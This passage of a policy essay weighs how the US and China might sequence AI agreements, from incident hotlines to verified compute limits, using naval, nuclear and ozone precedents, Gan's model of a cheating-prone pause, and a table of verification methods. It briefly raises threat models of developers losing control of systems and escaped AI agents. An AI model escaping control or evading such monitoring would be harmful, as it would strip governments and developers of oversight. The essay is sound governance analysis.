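Some rules would need rewriting for uncrewed vessels. Under the 1972 agreement, commanders must not "embarrass or endanger" other ships, and they use their own judgement to apply that rule. A programmer needs a distance in metres, so the negotiators would have to reopen the argument over fixed distances that the U.S. Navy won in 1971. Removing the crew also weakens the shared interest in avoiding collisions that made the agreement work. A captain who bumps an uncrewed boat risks much less than one who bumps a destroyer, and in 2016 a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone out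 of the water.

The comparison mostly fails outside the physical world. A Soviet destroyer flew a flag and could be in only one place, but an AI agent can work through rented computers in a third country. Its victim may not notice for weeks or may blame the wrong government. The first question in Gomez and colleagues' framework is whether AI caused the event at all, whereas the captains of two ships that collided knew what had caused the damage.

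Companies also run most AI systems. An admiral could discipline a pilot who flew too close, but the US government has no such authority over an AI company's engineers. Nobody controls every copy of a model that anyone can download, which is a bigger problem for China because almost all its leading models can be downloaded. Godek and Elmgren's industry subgroup is the closest substitute for the naval officers of 1972, but rival companies have less in common than the two navies did and more secrets to protect from each other.

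### Détente, parity and unanswered calls

Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, argued in an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, that American-Soviet agreements are a poor template for China. Washington and Moscow reached them during détente, when relations were improving. Their arsenals were roughly equal, their forces met all over the world, and both wanted to cut military spending. Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces mostly happen near China, and China's nuclear arsenal is smaller than America's. Beijing also relies on ambiguity about what it can do and how it would respond, especially over Taiwan, and fears that greater openness would encourage American risk-taking.

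Her argument is strong against limits on weapons but weaker against notices and hotlines. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did depend on rough parity.

Relations have also improved since she wrote. At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could test the thaw. Even if the thaw is short, it may last long enough for the two countries to sign an agreement, and the American-Soviet naval reviews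 continued after the thaw between those countries had ended.

American companies have better chips, and Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that keeping their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. But while rules for encounters near China's coast mostly protected American ships, an escaped AI agent or a stolen model could harm either country. Unequal capabilities matter more for reports of training runs, because the country that is behind learns more from the reports.

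Beijing's record of ignoring crisis lines is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Freeman and McFarland suggest appointing a non-partisan American coordinator, who would stay in the job when presidents change, and relying more on unofficial contacts. In 2020 the Pentagon learned through such contacts that China feared an American attack, which helped General Milley make his reassuring call. Ruhl's text-only line is another answer, because the port's engineers could act on a written notice while the leadership was still deciding what to say.

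China is less certain to send notices of its own. It has announced some missile tests voluntarily and has a formal notification agreement with Russia, so secrecy does not rule out such notices. Kühn and Williams note that Beijing puts "crisis prevention" ahead of "crisis management" and values recognition as a responsible great power. American negotiators might therefore do better to present the channel as a way to prevent accidents.

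### A proposed order

The order below is inferred from the historical cases, and neither government has adopted it. Each step begins only after a particular event, because dates set in advance would mean little if the conditions were missing.

| Step | What should trigger it | Historical finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete the incident channel | The next meeting of the AI dialogue | The 1963 hotline and 1988 launch notices asked little, in precise terms, and lasted |
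| 2. Exchange tests for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Each side names a technical office that can speak for its government | Expert panels gave the ozone treaty's members shared evidence for tighter rules |
| 3. Agree on conduct rules for uncrewed craft | A collision or seizure, or two years of uninterrupted maritime talks | The 1972 naval agreement followed serious collisions and needed a shared interest in avoiding them |
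| 4. Act jointly against misuse by third parties | An AI-assisted attack that harms both countries, or a weakness that both find in testing | West Germany accepted limits on sulphur after damage to its own forests |
| 5. Report large training runs | Both countries require such reports at home and can detect the largest runs from outside | Launch notices are credible because satellites see the launches |
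| 6. Negotiate verified limits | Engineers demonstrate a check that reveals compliance without revealing the model | The 1964 proposal to freeze missiles failed; a similar freeze succeeded in 1972, when satellites could count launchers |

Promises on human control should not be a step in the sequence. The leaders can repeat them at any summit, but no later step should depend on them, because a general promise may have little effect, as with the Basic Principles of 1972.

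Singer would begin with testing rather than notices. The two are compatible, and testing could start first if work on the channel stalls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, with secure channels and notices of training runs before verified limits, but its early stages are meant to prepare for a ban on training above a strict threshold.

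GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* goes further, claiming that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime and citing civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Aviation is a doubtful example because the Paris Convention of 1919, one of the first international treaties on flying, already covered sovereignty over airspace, the registration of aircraft and the licensing of pilots. The case for starting small with AI rests on the distrust between the U.S. and Chinese governments, so it would be weaker for a treaty among allies.

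The third and fourth steps are the most likely to come out of order, because a collision or an attack could prompt them at any time. Officials should therefore draft both agreements in advance, just as ozone negotiators had a convention ready when scientists found the hole. The fifth step should wait even if relations are good, because a government that could hide its largest runs would be tempted to report only the ones its rival already knew about. The discovery of a few hidden runs could discredit the incident notices too.

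## Would narrow agreements be enough for AI?

If Washington and Beijing followed the order the historical cases suggest, they would negotiate verified limits on AI last. Many people who worry about advanced AI think those limits should come first. They argue that the greatest danger lies in developing very capable systems, that notices and hotlines do not limit development, and that AI may advance faster than diplomats can negotiate. If they are right on all three points, the two governments could keep every narrow agreement and still fail to prevent the worst outcome.

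### The case against starting small

They fear that a developer could lose control of a highly capable system, or that someone could use one to do enormous harm. Some industry leaders now share this concern. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety is no longer enough. He says developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

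Nobody can measure this danger directly. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at 10 percent, but that is a personal judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The argument is therefore mostly about models that nobody has built yet, which makes it hard to prove or dismiss.

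Notices and hotlines do not limit development. The United States and Russia have exchanged launch notices for decades while building new missiles. An incident notice also helps only if officials can still contain the harm, so a prompt message to Beijing would be of little use if a developer had permanently lost control of a system.

The best current evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the uncertainties. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on the company's main benchmark index have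 risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the capabilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for any treaty that would limit what a model can do, because inspectors would have to measure those capabilities.

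Diplomacy usually moves more slowly than AI. The American-Soviet naval agreement took four years from proposal to signature, and the ozone protocol took six from the first talks. If AI progresses at twice its earlier pace, a four-year negotiation would span what used to be eight years of progress. But fast progress is not an argument against agreements to give notice, which are among the quickest to make. The White House announced the incident channel five days after Bessent proposed it. Fast progress is a reason to start work on limits early, since they will take the longest to agree.

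### What advocates of limits propose

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would license large training runs according to the computing power they use, and could stop a run, revoke a licence or dissolve a company. A treaty would commit states to the same rules. The plan depends on politically independent regulators, which China's one-party system lacks. Chinese local officials have also protected favoured industries from national rules. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a leading AI company might protect it in similar ways.

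The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, proposes a later and shorter pause in its Plan A. As summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

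Any temporary limit raises the question of how it should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that eight earlier arms and environmental agreements set no conditions for judging when their work was done. Most set a term or let parties leave. Finke recommends a five-year cap on the computing power of any training run. During those years, a new organisation would propose the safety conditions under which the parties could raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

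A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer but reverses its order. Finke would impose the limits at once and decide later when to relax them, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. A long period without AI accidents would be a poor condition for relaxing the limits, because it would be weak evidence about the safety of more powerful models and anyone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an accident.

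A framework convention on AI would stay closer to the original ozone design. Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian institute, proposed one in 2024. The Council of Europe already has a treaty called a framework convention on AI, which the United States signed in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap the development of any system, and it does not include China.

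### How long could a pause hold?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals could keep up a pause like the one in Plan A. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the time it needs to catch up is

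ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's rate of progress from copying to its rate from its own work when the leader stops. If δ is 0.13 and u is 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Suppose that both countries then pause. Neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that secretly broke the pause would catch up faster the longer it had waited. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

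Gan then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. Each government values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both race. Its expected results are:

- **Both pause:** a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **Both race:** a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.8, worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.
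- **A secret advance succeeds:** a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.8, worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the cheat.

If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating does not pay if

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.383

where m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w is the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most about 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would not both accept the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

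The result depends heavily on a few assumptions, as Gan's variations show.

| Change to the example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months, the end of the period the example covers |
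| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

The payoffs are invented, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. When Gan replaces the example's 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race with the 80 percent that the model itself produces, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to respond is then not credible, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the race carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, the countries gain too little from pausing, and the pause fails almost at once. Monitoring that only makes cheating unprofitable on average is also weak protection, because a secret advance at the start of the pause would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

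The model also leaves out the secrets that inspections reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle, and includes only the financial cost of inspections. It assumes that computing power grows at the same rate with or without a treaty. If a treaty also capped the number of chips, the follower's catch-up time would shrink more slowly or not at all, so a pause that covered only training would be the hardest kind to sustain.

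The finding that the time to respond gets shorter as chips accumulate is more reliable than the dates, because it holds in every version where a pause can begin. The countries' relative strength matters too. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for the monitoring in the example but not for monitoring at half the cost. Cheaper monitoring could therefore decide whether an agreement between near equals is possible. American chip restrictions presumably give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but they are also one of Beijing's main grievances.

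### Which checks are ready?

Two technical reports assess how governments could verify such limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check each other even if a well-funded government tried to cheat. The table combines their findings.

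| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre visits | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin at once if governments allowed access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents, but some people lie well |
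| National intelligence | Each side spies on the other | Available, but hard for third parties to confirm |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Each group can answer users but can't help train a large model | Needs minor changes to existing equipment, and physical access |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare chips' data traffic with the declared work | Needs research and testing |
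| Power sensors and partial re-runs | A trusted computer repeats part of the declared work and checks that the totals match | Needs research, and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Needs research; insecure chips may need replacing |

The verification methods that are ready now rely on people, while most of those that would reveal least about a rival's models need years of work. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can substitute for missing technology. But access is what rivals are least willing to give. A device that confirms compliance without exposing the model would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type, a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips, in less than two years.

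Some of the difficulties may grow. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. Improved algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips, which only a few companies can make, from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

### Sceptics of AI treaties

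Even a reliable check would not persuade everyone. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think the United States should not accept any binding limits. They think fears of AI-enabled weapons are exaggerated, doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" means, and expect companies and governments to deny inspectors the access they would need. Above all, they expect rivals to cheat and use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead.

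The Soviet germ-weapons programme is good evidence for their worry about cheating. But their claim that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" goes too far, since the Soviet Union let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. Their objection is strongest against limits that nobody can check, and advocates of verified limits share that objection. They also expect compliance to become harder to monitor as training becomes affordable to more countries. That is already true of older capabilities, though the most advanced models may still need very large projects. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study by the British research institute Chatham House, OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital.

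McBride and Thierer still think dialogue between countries is wise. A government that accepted their whole argument could keep the incident channel and exchange testing methods, neither of which limits American companies.

### Waiting for a crisis

Others would welcome binding rules but do not expect governments to agree on them before a crisis. Chatham House argues that the United States has little reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept outside access to its models and training methods. In this view, a serious AI crisis could make cooperation possible because doing nothing would then be worse for leaders than cooperating.

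Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a bargain over one AI problem can fall apart when another takes its place, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for and which of its risks matter. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer legislation and nearly failed when leaders started to see AI as a matter of economic strategy. Leicht expects heads of government to negotiate several narrow agreements in a hurry after particular shocks, and wants experts to prepare short texts that leaders could adopt in part. Chatham House similarly recommends that international organisations develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents before they need them.

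The ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis show that alarm can speed up cooperation, but a crisis does not guarantee a good result. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders set aside expert advice to satisfy the public's wish to punish Germany. Waiting for a crisis also assumes that people can recover from the first great AI disaster, which advocates of early limits doubt. And if an American system caused a disaster in China, Beijing might treat it as an attack before anyone proposed a treaty.

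This is the best reason to have small agreements in place beforehand, and it supports Kelly and colleagues' case for a habit of talking. Analysts whom ABC News interviewed after the September summit thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but that modest steps could lead to closer ties. The historical evidence that modest steps have this effect is mixed, but a channel that carried one accurate message in a crisis would be worth having even if it led to nothing larger.

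### Can governments do both?

Developing verification does not require a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot projects with companies, and "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat the devices. A government could pay for all of this while its diplomats exchanged notices with Beijing. Much of this work would also help it check whether companies follow domestic rules.

The United States and the Soviet Union once signed a narrow agreement while working on how to verify a limit on nuclear tests. At their Moscow summit in May 1988, they signed the launch-notice agreement and agreed to a joint experiment in measuring nuclear explosions. That summer, each country sent scientists to the other's test site to measure an underground blast. The results helped them agree on inspections for their 1974 limit on the size of tests, which entered into force in 1990. Relations were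 improving quickly and the two countries were already negotiating larger cuts, so the example shows that the two kinds of work are compatible, not that one leads to the other.

An AI version could begin with engineers from both countries trying to cheat the devices on a small group of chips that held nothing secret. It might offer China something that notices do not, a loosening of export controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might replace some sweeping export bans with narrower rules if it could verify how buyers use its chips. However, Washington has kept export controls out of the AI talks, and it would have to be confident in the devices first.

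Starting work on verification early matters more than the order in which governments sign the agreements. If limits have to wait until engineers demonstrate a way to check them, and nobody funds that work, the limits will wait indefinitely. Halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months to the pause in Gan's example, more than any other change Gan tries. Scher and Thiergart list work that must start early because later effort could not speed it up much, including trusted data centres and records of where existing chips are. Spending on this work would be a better sign of whether governments take limits seriously than the number of meetings they hold.

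A small agreement could still become an excuse to do no more, as the partial nuclear test ban may have been for a few years. The risk seems smaller with AI notices, because they do not remove the harm that alarms people. They also would not displace a larger agreement, because none is currently on offer. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development.

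The more specific danger is secrecy. Governments will probably share more about their accidents if they promise to keep the notices confidential, but the public then learns less about how often AI systems fail, and voters may see no reason to demand limits. The two governments could reduce this problem by publishing a yearly count of notices by type of incident, without naming companies or giving technical details. China might object even to that, and a low count could simply mean that one side had stopped reporting.
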